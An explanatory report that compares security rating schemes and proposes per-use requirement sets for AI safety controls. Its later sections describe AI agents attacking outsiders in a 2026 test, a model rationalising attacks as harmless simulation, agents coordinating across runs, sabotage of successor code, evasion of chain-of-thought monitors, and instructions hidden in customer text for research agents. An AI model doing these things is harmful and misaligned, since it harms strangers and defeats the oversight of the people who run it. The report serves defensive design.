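| C2 | F-C2 | E2 |
| B1 | F-B1 | E3 |
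| B2 | F-B2 | E4 |
| B3 | F-B3 | E5 |
| A1 | F-B3 | E6 |

The pairs in the table can be ranked in a single order, but ITSEC allowed many other pairs. A product with F-C2 functions and E5 assurance has fewer features than one with F-B1 and E3, but much better evidence that they work, so neither rating meets all the requirements of the other. If a product could combine any of the five Orange Book function classes with any selection of the other five function classes, there would be 5 × 2⁵ = 160 sets of functions. With six passing levels of assurance, there would be 960 possible ratings, compared with six passing classes in the Orange Book.

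ITSEC warned that some combinations made little sense, such as military labels with low assurance. The National Research Council worried that so many ratings would confuse people and that companies might skimp on assurance for commercial reasons. It also complained that the draft's integrity and availability classes were all-or-nothing, and suggested giving each its own series of levels.

The same distinction matters for AI safeguards. Two companies might use identical sandboxes, but one paid skilled attackers to test its sandbox for a month and the other only read the manual. If both report only a sandbox strength of 3, nobody can see the difference. ITSEC's approach would add a rating for the evidence, but each target had a single assurance level for all its functions. A developer that needed stronger evidence for its sandbox than for its monitoring would therefore have had to consider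 writing more than one target.

### The Common Criteria keep a scale for evidence

By the early 1990s, a company that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic often had to pay for two evaluations. The US centre accepted only American manufacturers, which had encouraged other countries to set up their own schemes. In 1993, NIST and the NSA announced they would work with Canada and the European countries on shared rules, as the *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* record. These became the Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC.

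The Common Criteria let buyers write a protection profile, which sets security requirements for a type of product without specifying how a manufacturer must meet them. *Protection Profile for Retransmission Device* (2025), for example, defines the device's boundary, the threats and the assumptions about its surroundings before it lists the requirements. It comes from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the NSA-run body that oversees evaluations in the United States. A protection profile is closer to the requirement sets in earlier sections than to a list of ratings.

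The Common Criteria kept separate numbered levels for assurance, from EAL1 to EAL7. NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level* defines each level as a set of assurance requirements at one point on a "predefined assurance scale". A higher number meant a more thorough examination, but a buyer could not tell from the number what the evaluators had examined.

Manufacturers advertised EALs anyway, and their product literature often didn't list the properties behind the number, according to GovLoop's *Common Criteria What Some Vendors Don't Tell You*. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* says that companies typically chose a narrow part of the product for evaluation and then claimed a high level of assurance. Forum Systems sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but the problem follows from the rules it describes. Suppose one company submits only a firewall's login system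 for an EAL4 evaluation, and another submits the whole firewall for EAL2. Buyers would know less about the first firewall, even though it has the higher number.

Separating function from assurance helped only if buyers read both parts. The assurance level was a single number, shorter than the description of the product's security functions, and many people seem to have treated it as a rating of the whole product.

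### The US scheme drops the levels

Early Common Criteria evaluations still required extensive design documents. Lipner reports that, from the late 1990s, researchers looking for flaws in commercial products showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. By 2005, several national schemes were questioning the process. The Common Criteria members eventually decided that examining designs in detail brought no benefit, and they moved towards narrowly specified features and tests.

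In the United States, from October 2007, NIAP accepted products that met a US government profile or were aiming for EAL4 or above (NIAP, 2008). It stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels in 2013, according to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*. In 2014, it said that broad evaluations of operating systems, the main purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

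A product now has to conform exactly to an approved profile, under rules set out in the Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), so the manufacturer can't leave out requirements or add claims of its own. According to atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, NIAP also requires each profile to cover a product's core function, meaning the main purpose for which the company markets it. A firewall company, for example, can no longer get a certificate for its product's login system alone.

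A profile's requirements can vary by buyer. Some profiles include optional requirements, and the NSA's *CSfC Components List* makes certain options compulsory for products that customers combine in the NSA's own security designs. The NSA's set therefore includes everything in NIAP's set plus these options, so the two can be ranked without either body giving its set a number.

NIAP lists 52 protection profiles and 81 product evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with the 76 evaluations Lipner counts over the Orange Book's fifteen years. The higher number of evaluations is little evidence of better security, because the market is much larger and the tests are narrower. But the figures do suggest that one national scheme can manage dozens of separate requirement sets.

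### Complaints about profiles

Some buyers suspect that a certificate without a high EAL offers less security. The consultancy Corsec disputes this in *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, and says the move away from high EALs came partly from the money and time they required. The suspicion has some basis, because evaluators who used to study a product's design might have found flaws that a fixed list of tests misses, even if the overall record of those studies was poor.

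Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation* explains that listings for some profile-based evaluations contain the old label "EAL 1", which readers easily mistake for a low grade when it is what the profile specifies. Evaluations with and without levels also both continue internationally, so a buyer may have to compare two kinds of certificate.

Exact conformance brings back a fault of the Orange Book, because a company that builds more protection than the profile describes gets no extra credit, just as LOCK got none for going beyond A1. The Orange Book did offer most products a higher class to aim for, whereas every product that passes a profile has met the same minimum, and the authorities have to revise the profile to raise it.

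Protection profiles need continual revision. NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025) is the sixth version since 2014, and nearly four years passed between the fifth and the sixth. A new type of product may have no suitable profile. The Orange Book also became outdated, but only one document needed updating.

Meeting a profile also doesn't prove that a product is free of dangerous flaws. In September 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) raised concerns about NIAP's evaluation and certification process after auditing the Defense Department's response to vulnerabilities in two Ivanti security products. A few months earlier, NIAP had revised its rules on which known vulnerabilities keep a product off its approved list. atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation* reports that the main test is whether a vulnerability is "crucial", and its next question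 is what counts as crucial.

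## Standards that rate each component separately

US government agencies give most of their computer systems three security ratings, one each for confidentiality (keeping information from the wrong people), integrity and availability. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, each rating is low, moderate or high, depending on how much harm the loss of that property would cause. For example, a minor financial loss is rated low, while deaths or the failure of one of the agency's main functions are rated high.

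### From 27 profiles to three levels

FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant that supplies a large military base. The plant's control system holds live sensor readings, which would do no harm if they leaked but could do catastrophic harm if they were wrong or missing. It also holds routine administrative records, which rate low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system's rating for each objective is the highest of any information in it, so the system rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability, which is the join of the two profiles. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak of details about the control system itself could do more harm than a leak of the records.

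Under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), known as FIPS 200, the highest of the agency's three ratings then becomes the system's overall level. Three ratings with three possible values each give 27 profiles, of which one is low overall, seven are moderate and 19 are high.

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which makes rules for US government computers used for military, intelligence and similar work, rejects that last step. Under its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), a system keeps all three ratings, which officials write in the form M-M-H. The table applies both rules to the power plant and to another FIPS 199 example, an office system that holds sensitive contract details before the agency invites bids.

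| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | FIPS 200 | CNSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts office | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate | M-M-L |
| Power plant | Moderate | High | High | High | M-H-H |

The difference affects which protections a system starts with. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) has one baseline, or starting list of security controls, for each overall level. The moderate baseline includes a spare site for storing backups and another for running the system, while the low baseline includes neither. The contracts office therefore starts with both, although its managers decided an outage would do only limited harm. NIST lets an agency remove such controls if the original rating justifies the removal, a risk assessment supports it, and it doesn't weaken protection for information that security depends on.

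NIST uses the highest rating because the three objectives depend on one another, so a failure in one usually affects the others. An intruder who steals an administrator's password, for instance, may be able to read files, change them and shut the system down. This dependence is a good reason not to treat the ratings as independent, but it applies to some controls much more than others. NIST lists 56 controls and enhancements that support only one objective, 39 of them for availability. Emergency power, for example, keeps a system running but does little to keep its contents secret.

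CNSS argues that keeping three ratings allows more specific baselines and leaves less to adjust later. Its tables record which objectives each control supports, and a control can support more than one, so the method still allows for the dependence between objectives that concerns NIST. Nine lists of controls, one for each rating of each objective, are enough to cover all 27 profiles, because the starting set for a profile such as M-M-L is the union of three lists.

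NIST and CNSS also make different assumptions about attackers. In its baselines, NIST doesn't assume that an organisation has malicious insiders or faces persistent, well-resourced attackers, and agencies with either threat are likely to need additional controls. CNSS assumes both and adds some minimum protection against them. A system with three high ratings could therefore have weaker protection at a civilian agency than at an intelligence agency.

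CNSS forbids officials from changing a system's ratings to get stricter or looser controls. They must adjust the controls themselves and record why. This keeps the description of what a system needs separate from the description of what it has. Anthropic's early safety levels did not separate the two.

### The lowest rating in FIPS 140-3

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and looks after the keys. Before 1995, each US government office had to assess encryption products itself, without standard requirements. Accredited laboratories now test them under a joint US and Canadian programme, described in NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). The current standard, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels and 11 areas of requirements, including user authentication, physical security,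 key management and the module's self-tests.

A module can reach different levels in different areas, and its overall level is the lowest of them. Suppose three encryption cards have these ratings:

| Card | Physical security | The other ten areas | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cards A and B both include card C, and neither includes the other, but all three are Level 2. A buyer who keeps the card in a guarded building, where few attackers could touch it, might prefer A, while one who has to leave it in an unattended roadside cabinet might prefer B. The standard allows for surroundings ranging from guarded facilities to completely unprotected places, but a buyer can't tell from the overall level which card suits which place.

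When the lowest area rating sets the overall rating, the overall rating leaves out more detail as the number of areas grows. If a module could have any combination of the four levels in the 11 areas, there would be 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, profiles. About 96% of them would be Level 1 overall, because a single 1 is enough. Real modules vary much less, since manufacturers usually aim for the same level in every area.

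NIST's *FIPS-140-3, Revised DRAFT Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009) returned to four levels after an earlier draft proposed five. It also capped software modules at Level 2 overall, so a software company whose module did better in some areas could not have shown this in the overall level.

### Why needs use the highest rating and achievements the lowest

FIPS 200 summarises by the highest rating because it describes what a system needs, while FIPS 140-3 summarises by the lowest because it describes what a product achieves. Suppose a project needs protection of at least (2,1,3) at three boundaries, so its highest need is 3. If a product's lowest rating is also 3, a buyer can be sure it is strong enough at every boundary without seeing either profile.

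Summarizing a product by its highest rating and a project by its lowest need would be unsafe. A product rated (3,1,1) would count as a 3, and a project that needs (1,3,1) would count as a 1. The product would look more than good enough, but it is rated only 1 at the second boundary, where the project needs a 3.

Comparing the safe summaries also rules out many suitable products. A product rated (2,1,3) exactly meets the project's needs, but it fails this comparison because its lowest rating is 1 and the project's highest need is 3. With three boundaries and ratings from 1 to 3, there are 729 ways to pair a need with a product. The product is good enough in 216 of these pairs, but comparing the summaries confirms it in only 102, or 47%. In the other 114, a buyer who relied on the summaries would reject a suitable product or pay for a stronger one.

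An AI rule that compares a model's required safety level with a company's achieved one has to use the same two summaries.

### Seven ratings in IEC 62443

IEC 62443, an international family of standards for industrial control systems, can leave the ratings unsummarised. An engineer divides a plant into zones and gives each a vector, which is a list of levels for seven "foundational requirements". The levels run from 0 to 4 and depend on the attacker:

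- Level 0 sets no requirement.
- Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse.
- Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple methods, few resources and general skills.
- Level 3 covers sophisticated attackers with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems.
- Level 4 covers similar attackers with far more resources and stronger motivation.

Part 3-3 of the standard gives {2 2 0 1 3 1 3} as an example target for a zone containing a plant's basic process control system, the equipment that runs its everyday operations.

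| Requirement | Target | What the entry means for this zone |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 2 | Simple deliberate attacks should not get past the checks on people, programs and devices |
| Use control | 2 | Limits on what each user may do should withstand the same attacks |
| System integrity | 0 | No particular protection against unauthorised changes |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | Protection against accidental or casual disclosure |
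| Restricted data flow | 3 | Barriers between networks should withstand sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems |
| Timely response to events | 1 | Basic recording and reporting of security problems |
| Resource availability | 3 | The system should keep running under sophisticated attack |

The example mainly shows how to write a vector, and a target of 0 for integrity would be a strange choice in most real plants. But the overall pattern is reasonable, because a plant may have few secrets worth stealing and still be dangerous if an attacker can reach its controls or disable them.

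Engineers can compare a product with this target one entry at a time. A workstation that can provide {3 3 2 3 0 0 1}, for example, meets the first four entries but falls short on data flow, response to events and availability. Calling it a "Level 3 workstation", after its highest rating, would hide these shortfalls because the zone's highest need is also 3. The vector shows the engineer what to add, such as a separate firewall to restrict the flow of data.

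The standard uses separate vectors for the target, for what a product can provide when configured properly, and for what the installed system achieves. An AI company could make the same distinction, because a sandbox that can block internet access protects nobody if a tester leaves the connection open.

The vectors are harder to use than a single number. There are 5⁷, or 78,125, possible vectors, and two engineers could easily disagree about whether an entry should be 2 or 3. The levels still put an attacker's skills, resources and motivation on one scale, as RAND's classes do.

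### Which form people use

There is little public evidence on how often people use the separate ratings, but some officials must use them. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Security Systems Control Guidance*, for example, requires the department to use CNSS's method for all its national security systems.

Elsewhere, the overall level is often easier to find than the level in each area. Buyers can search the official list of cryptographic modules by overall security level, but the search options in the manual from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security don't include the level in each area. *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a guide from the security company SecureW2, notes that the two can differ. A buyer who wants the details can open the product's public security policy. DataLocker's policy for the DL4FE, a storage product, is 38 pages long and has a section on security levels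 near the beginning.

Federal agencies can also optionally recover some of the detail that FIPS 200 removes. NIST's catalogue, reproduced in part in *RA-2 Security Categorization*, lets an agency rank systems within an overall level, for instance by dividing moderate systems into lower, middle and higher groups. This suggests that three levels are too coarse for some agencies. But the finer scale still doesn't show whether a system needs more secrecy or a better backup site.

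Even specialists in IEC 62443 sometimes speak of a whole network as having one level. Waterfall Security's *Cybersecurity in Power Generation* (2024) argues that only Level 4 deals with attacks by states and that classifying every network at Level 4 would be extraordinarily expensive. Waterfall has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells alternatives to conventional cybersecurity controls. Part of the cost comes from raising every network to the same level, and Waterfall itself proposes dividing a power plant into zones with different protections.

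As these examples show, people can search, buy and argue using a single number even when the standard keeps separate ratings. The examples don't establish how many buyers make bad choices as a result.

### Tailoring and overlays

NIST's catalogue has a further way to depart from a level. After choosing a baseline, an agency tailors it to the system. It can

- inherit a control from elsewhere, such as the guards at a shared building,
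- leave out controls that don't apply, such as rules for wireless networks where there are none,
- replace a control with another that gives comparable protection,
- fill in blanks, such as how many failed logins should lock an account, and
- add controls for particular threats.

For example, locking a screen could be dangerous in a control room where staff have to act immediately, so NIST suggests that stronger physical security might replace the lock. A small organisation that can't divide a sensitive job between two people might audit its staff more often or vet them more thoroughly.

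Tailoring makes the baselines much less rigid but also less informative, because two systems with the moderate baseline may have quite different controls. An agency has to record its reasons for removing a control, but an inspector has to read the security plan to check the decision. CNSS adds that an organisation can't remove a control merely because it lacks the resources. The control still applies, and officials have to record the gap.

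With an overlay, organisations don't each have to make the same changes themselves. CNSS describes it as "bulk tailoring agreed to by subject matter experts". Its overlays cover areas such as spacecraft, classified information and personal data, and each begins with questions that help officials decide whether it applies. The SL5 Standard for AI companies is also an overlay.

An overlay can remove controls as well as add them, so two overlays can't always be combined by merging their requirements. If one requires a control that another removes, CNSS leaves several officials to resolve the conflict together. Some controls also create risks. Video cameras improve physical security but record how staff behave, so CNSS requires officials to consult a privacy specialist before installing them.

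Controls can also overlap, as the measures in RAND's lists do, so a system may fail one control and still have the capability it supports. NIST suggests grouping controls into capabilities, such as secure remote login, and judging whether each capability works.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST began work on overlays for AI systems in 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), a project page that acquired its new name in October after the president's order on terminology, lists five use cases:

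- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot,
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI,
- using a single AI agent,
- using several agents together, and
- security controls for AI developers.

The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. As of its October 20 update, the project page listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, which covers predictive AI. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Organisations will not have to use the overlays.

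The outline uses two business examples, predicting when machinery needs maintenance and screening job applications. It proposes nearly 60 controls and enhancements, including preventing data from leaving a network, isolating processes from one another and analysing activity in real time. For each one, the overlay would give the relevant stage of the AI system's life, any changes to the control's wording and the attacks it addresses. NIST gives more detail on the "least privilege" control, which would require an organisation to give models and automated data pipelines, as well as people, only the access they need for their tasks.

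In its overlays, NIST assumes that every AI system is rated moderate and already has the moderate baseline controls. This lets NIST avoid repeating controls that many organisations already use and focus each overlay on what is different about AI. The approach combines one level of a scale with a separate set of requirements for each kind of AI, and an organisation that uses several kinds can combine their overlays.

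A moderate rating seems reasonable for a program that schedules repairs, but it is too low for some of the systems in the other overlays. If stolen weights could help someone kill large numbers of people, the impact of losing confidentiality would be high under FIPS 199. The moderate baseline also doesn't assume malicious insiders or persistent attackers, who are among the main threats to a frontier developer. NIST says it will revisit the assumption and has invited alternatives.

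Confidentiality, integrity and availability also mainly concern an organisation's own information and systems, a problem that changing "moderate" to "high" would not solve. In AISI's test in July, agents tried to deceive and attack outsiders while the sandbox around AISI's own systems held. This does not clearly count as a loss of integrity, which FIPS 199 defines as the unauthorised modification or destruction of information. Controls on outgoing traffic would still help to contain an agent, but the three ratings give an organisation no obvious place to record how much containment it needs.

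NIST's catalogue can fill this gap because an overlay can add controls that no baseline includes. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents as systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision, so the overlay for agents is the most likely place for rules about sandboxes and remote execution. NIST proposed in January to release that overlay last.

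## Writing AI requirements as sets: a worked specification

The specification below gives each use of a model its own list of requirements and no overall level. It draws on published company frameworks, accounts of the incidents in 2026, and older ideas such as protection profiles and overlays. No company or regulator has adopted it. Its time limits and attacker classes are examples, and a standards body would have to choose its own.

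### What a requirement contains

"Use a sandbox" is a poor requirement because a company could meet it with a sandbox that any capable agent can escape. A better requirement specifies the asset, the boundary, the threat, the result the company must achieve, and the evidence that it has done so. For a sandbox, the asset is the host machine and the other jobs on it, the boundary is between the agent's commands and the host's kernel, and the threat is an agent that tries to break out. The required result is that no agent can take control of the host. The evidence is a test in which a model as capable as the agent tries to take control and fails, and the company can choose any product that passes.

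Some requirements imply weaker ones. "Weights 4" below means that most attempts by RAND's class 4 attackers to steal the weights fail, and "Weights 2" means the same for class 2. A company that meets Weights 4 also meets Weights 2, so its list needs only the stronger one. One requirement implies another only if the asset and boundary are the same and the stronger requirement covers every threat the weaker one does. Monitoring an agent for break-ins doesn't imply monitoring customers for questions about pathogens, even though companies call both "monitoring".

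Safety engineers already rank protections one hazard at a time. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe Safety Integrity Levels, targets that engineers set after assessing a particular risk. Car makers have their own version. Feakins and colleagues would like similar industry standards for the separate hazards behind AI companies' safety levels, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels.

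### An internal model that automates AI research

This model writes and runs experiments inside the company, so it can change the code that trains and monitors its successors. The attackers in the table come from Anthropic's recommendations for automated research, and two of the results come from OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do and wants training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

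| Requirement | Asset | Boundary | Threat | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 4 | Model weights | Storage and the outside world | State-backed groups (RAND's class 4) | Most attempts at theft fail | An outside team targets the buildings, staff and computers |
| Sandbox | Host machine and other jobs | Agent's commands and the host's kernel | An agent tries to break out | No agent takes control of the host | An equally capable model tries to escape |
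| Network 2 | Other people's systems | Agent and the internet | An agent attacks or contacts outsiders | The agent has no route to the live internet | An equally capable model searches for a route |
| Remote tools | Other people's systems | Agent and services on other machines | An agent uses a service to get around the network rules | Services reach nothing that the sandbox can't | Testers request forbidden pages through every service |
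| Run separation | Other runs | One agent and another | Agents share flaws or plan together | Agents in separate runs can't exchange messages | Testers plant messages and see whether other runs find them |
| Code review | Training code and safeguards | A proposed change and the working system | The AI sabotages its successor | No change takes effect before an independent review | Testers submit hidden sabotage and count what reviewers catch |
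| Two-person control | The model's instructions and safeguards | One employee and control of the model | Any insider, including the chief executive | Nobody can redirect the model or disable a safeguard alone | Auditors check permissions and attempt a forbidden change |
| Live monitoring | Systems inside and outside the company | The limits of the agent's task | An agent misuses access it legitimately has | Staff receive an alert within 30 minutes | Testers stage incidents at random times |
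| Halt 2 | Anyone the model could harm | A running model and its next output | The model continues after someone finds a problem | Output stops within a minute of a decision, and automatically if nobody clears an alert in 30 minutes | Unannounced drills, some with the halt system broken |
| Records | The log of agents' actions | The log and anyone who might alter it | An agent or employee hides what happened | No agent or single employee can change an entry | Testers try to alter one |

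The requirements in the evidence column are the hardest to meet. Suppose testers hide 30 pieces of sabotage in proposed code and the reviewers catch all of them. Reviewers who miss one piece in ten would still have about a 4% chance of a perfect score, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. A perfect score therefore suggests only that reviewers miss fewer than 10%, which may not be good enough if one missed piece could corrupt the next model. Real sabotage by a capable AI may also be harder to spot than anything the testers think of.

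### A public model with biological misuse risk

The second model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts such a model in the second of three tiers for weapons, and measures the help against what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Harm would most likely come through a customer, so most of the requirements concern what customers can get from the model.

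| Requirement | Asset | Boundary | Threat | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 2 | Model weights | Storage and the outside world | Hackers looking for easy targets (RAND's class 2) | Most attempts at theft fail | An outside team attacks with similar resources |
| Biology filter | The public | Customers and dangerous answers | Novices who want a known weapon | Testers can't obtain a usable set of instructions | Biologists and jailbreak specialists try for several weeks |
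| Jailbreak response | The public | A known jailbreak and continued access | Someone publishes a working jailbreak | The company blocks it within two days | Timed drills with newly found jailbreaks |
| User vetting | Looser access meant for scientists | Ordinary customers and that access | Impostors | Only people the company has checked get looser access | Testers apply with false credentials |
| Retraining limits | The model's refusals | Customers' training data and the model | Customers train the refusals away | Retrained copies still refuse | Testers try to remove the refusals |
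| Usage review | The public | Separate requests that form one project | A customer splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking parts | Staff identify the project within a day | Testers split up a staged project |
| Halt 1 | Anyone the model could harm | A running model and its next output | The model continues after someone finds a problem | Output stops within an hour of a decision | Timed drills |

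The table sets the required results and lets developers choose the methods, because some of the best measures come long before release. Feakins and colleagues work through an example in which a model learns about dangerous biology from its pretraining text. The developer can't remove all such text, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then adds a further method because that training is imperfect. It must also decide whether to accept the risk that training on human feedback will make the model flatter its users. Any of these steps could help the model meet the biology filter requirement. If the rule specified a particular filter, the developer would get no credit for cleaner training data.

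### A cyber test with internet access and safeguards off

In the third use, an outside tester measures the agent's full hacking ability by switching off the developer's filters against cyber misuse and giving the agent some internet access. AISI paused its highest-risk tests of this kind after its July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how the institute designs them. By October 1, AISI could resume most of its testing.

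Six of the set's nine requirements are the same as for the research model: Sandbox, Remote tools, Run separation, Live monitoring, Halt 2 and Records. The other three are in the table.

| Requirement | Asset | Boundary | Threat | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | Other people's systems | Agent and the internet | An agent attacks or contacts outsiders | The agent reaches only listed sites and can't post to them without approval | Testers try unlisted sites and unapproved posts |
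| Test design | Strangers | The task and real people | Attacking an outsider would help the agent succeed | Attacking a real person's system can't help to complete the task | A second team looks for such routes before the test |
| Clean-up | People outside the test | The end of the test and the public internet | Accounts, files or harmful code remain online | Staff remove them and tell anyone affected within a day | Auditors compare the records with what is still online |

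None of the nine requirements depends on the model behaving well. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model does what its testers expect. The set has no requirement for the model's weights, because this tester accesses the model through its developer and never holds a copy.

Live monitoring needs particularly careful evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, re-created the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepts a model's explanation could dismiss an attack as part of the exercise, so some of the staged incidents should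 include a plausible but false excuse.

### Comparing and combining the three sets

The next table puts the sets side by side. The last column is the union for a company that uses one model for research and also sells it to the public.

| Requirement | Research | Public | Cyber test | Research and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| Sandbox | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Network | 2 | – | 1 | 2 |
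| Remote tools | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Run separation | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Code review | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Two-person control | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Live monitoring | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Halt | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Records | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Biology filter | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Jailbreak response | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| User vetting | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Retraining limits | – | Yes | – | Yes |
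| Usage review | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Test design | – | – | Yes | – |
| Clean-up | – | – | Yes | – |

All three pairs of uses are incomparable. The research set is the longest, but it leaves out two of the cyber test's nine requirements, Test design and Clean-up, and covers only two of the public model's seven, Weights 2 and Halt 1. A company could therefore protect its research model against spies, saboteurs and its own chief executive, and still have no safeguard against a customer asking that model how to grow a pathogen.

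The union has 15 requirements, because Weights 4 and Halt 2 replace the weaker versions. It makes more sense for the company to run two environments, because in a single one Network 2 would prevent the public model from searching the web for customers. The weights are the same in both, so every copy needs Weights 4. Network 2 applies only to the research environment, and the biology filter only to the public one. The company also needs separate evidence for each environment, since a successful halt in a research cluster doesn't show that the company can stop a service with millions of customers.

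Using the model for both purposes can also create a danger that neither set covers. If the company uses customers' conversations as research data, a customer could hide instructions in a conversation for the research agents to read. The combined use needs a sixteenth requirement, that research agents can't take instructions from customers' text.

### How capabilities add requirements

Let R(C) be the set of requirements for a model with capabilities C in a given use. If the model gains capabilities and now has a larger set D that contains C, then R(D) must include R(C). A new dangerous capability may add or strengthen requirements, but it can't remove any. For any two sets of capabilities C and D, R(C ∪ D) must include both R(C) and R(D), and may need additional requirements if the capabilities are more dangerous together.

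Suppose the public model becomes able to help experts design new biological weapons. Anthropic's recommendations would then raise the requirement from Weights 2 to Weights 4 and leave the other six requirements unchanged. If the model later becomes good at breaking into networks, the company adds a cyber filter and keeps the biology filter. On a single scale, these two changes might appear as one step from Level 3 to Level 4, or as no step.

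Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has a capability. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. It also treats a single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to bring them out. The specification's requirements likewise apply when there is reasonable doubt about whether a model has a capability.

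A new capability can also undermine old evidence without changing the list of requirements. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. The research set already contains Live monitoring, but if the model reaches this tier, earlier tests no longer show that the monitoring works. The company then has to repeat the tests or treat the requirement as unmet.

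A requirement may still come off the list if the threat has gone or the requirement was a mistake, but whoever removes it must do so openly and give a reason. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers, but kept the standard's name. Under this specification, readers would have seen the change as a weaker threat in one row of a table.

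### Exceptions and replacement safeguards

Lists of requirements normally join every item with "and", so they don't allow for alternatives. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that also needs an "or". It suggests that AI systems are probably safe if they can't copy themselves and survive on their own, or if the company has secured their weights and monitors their actions well enough. Either the set {inability to copy} or the set {secure weights, monitoring} would be enough. A list that required all three items would exclude systems that are probably safe under this argument.

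The specification allows alternatives as recorded exceptions. For example, METR's testing platform can't give part of a sandbox both a GPU and a separate kernel. A company with a similar system might record an exception for one experiment like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement not met | Sandbox, for the part of the experiment that uses a GPU |
| Reason | The company's hardened sandbox software can't use the GPU |
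| Replacement | A machine that runs no other jobs |
| What the replacement covers | An agent that takes over the machine finds no neighbouring jobs |
| What remains open | The agent could falsify its own results or attack the software that manages the machine |
| Evidence | Testers take over such a machine and look for routes to others |
| Owner of the remaining risk | The head of research infrastructure |
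| End of the exception | After 30 days, or immediately if a more capable model uses the machine |

Most of these entries have precedents. Safety engineers keep hazard logs, and Feakins and colleagues explain that a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. OpenAI's governance framework requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. 卜 reports that under OpenAI's training guidelines, someone outside the team that wrote the safety argument must write a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it. A similar dissenting report would suit any exception for a serious danger.

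The owner's discretion is a weakness. In Britain, a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an owner can stop when further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle partly because a danger of near-infinite severity would otherwise rule out every deployment with even a negligible chance of causing it. But an AI company bears much of the cost of extra safety, and much of the risk falls on strangers. The owner of an exception that could lead to mass deaths should therefore not be someone whose project would be delayed by further safety work.

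Exceptions that look reasonable separately can also create a risk together. A company might replace Code review in one project and Network 2 in another with approval by the same overworked engineer, so that both replacements depend on one person. The company should therefore keep its records of exceptions in one place, where a reviewer can see what each replacement depends on.

### When requirements conflict

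An AI that does research leaves records full of the company's secrets, such as training methods and failed experiments. Storing all these records in one place helps monitors notice patterns, but it also gives a thief a single target. It would undo much of the compartmentalisation that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for algorithmic insights, since anyone who could read the whole log would know more of the secrets than any researcher does.

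The company could keep each log in its own compartment, run the monitoring software there, and send only alerts to a central team. This protects the secrets better than a central log does, but agents that spread an attack over several compartments may never trigger an alert in any of them. The agents in OpenAI's July incident cooperated on that scale, so this weakness matters. A company might still accept it if it worries more about spies than about its own AI, and might otherwise prefer the central log.

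Full network isolation creates another conflict. A network with no outside connections is hard for an agent to leave, but an auditor in another city can't watch what happens inside. The auditor could work on site, but then the company has to trust another person with its secrets. A one-way link could send records out without letting commands in, but an agent or an employee might hide stolen data in the records.

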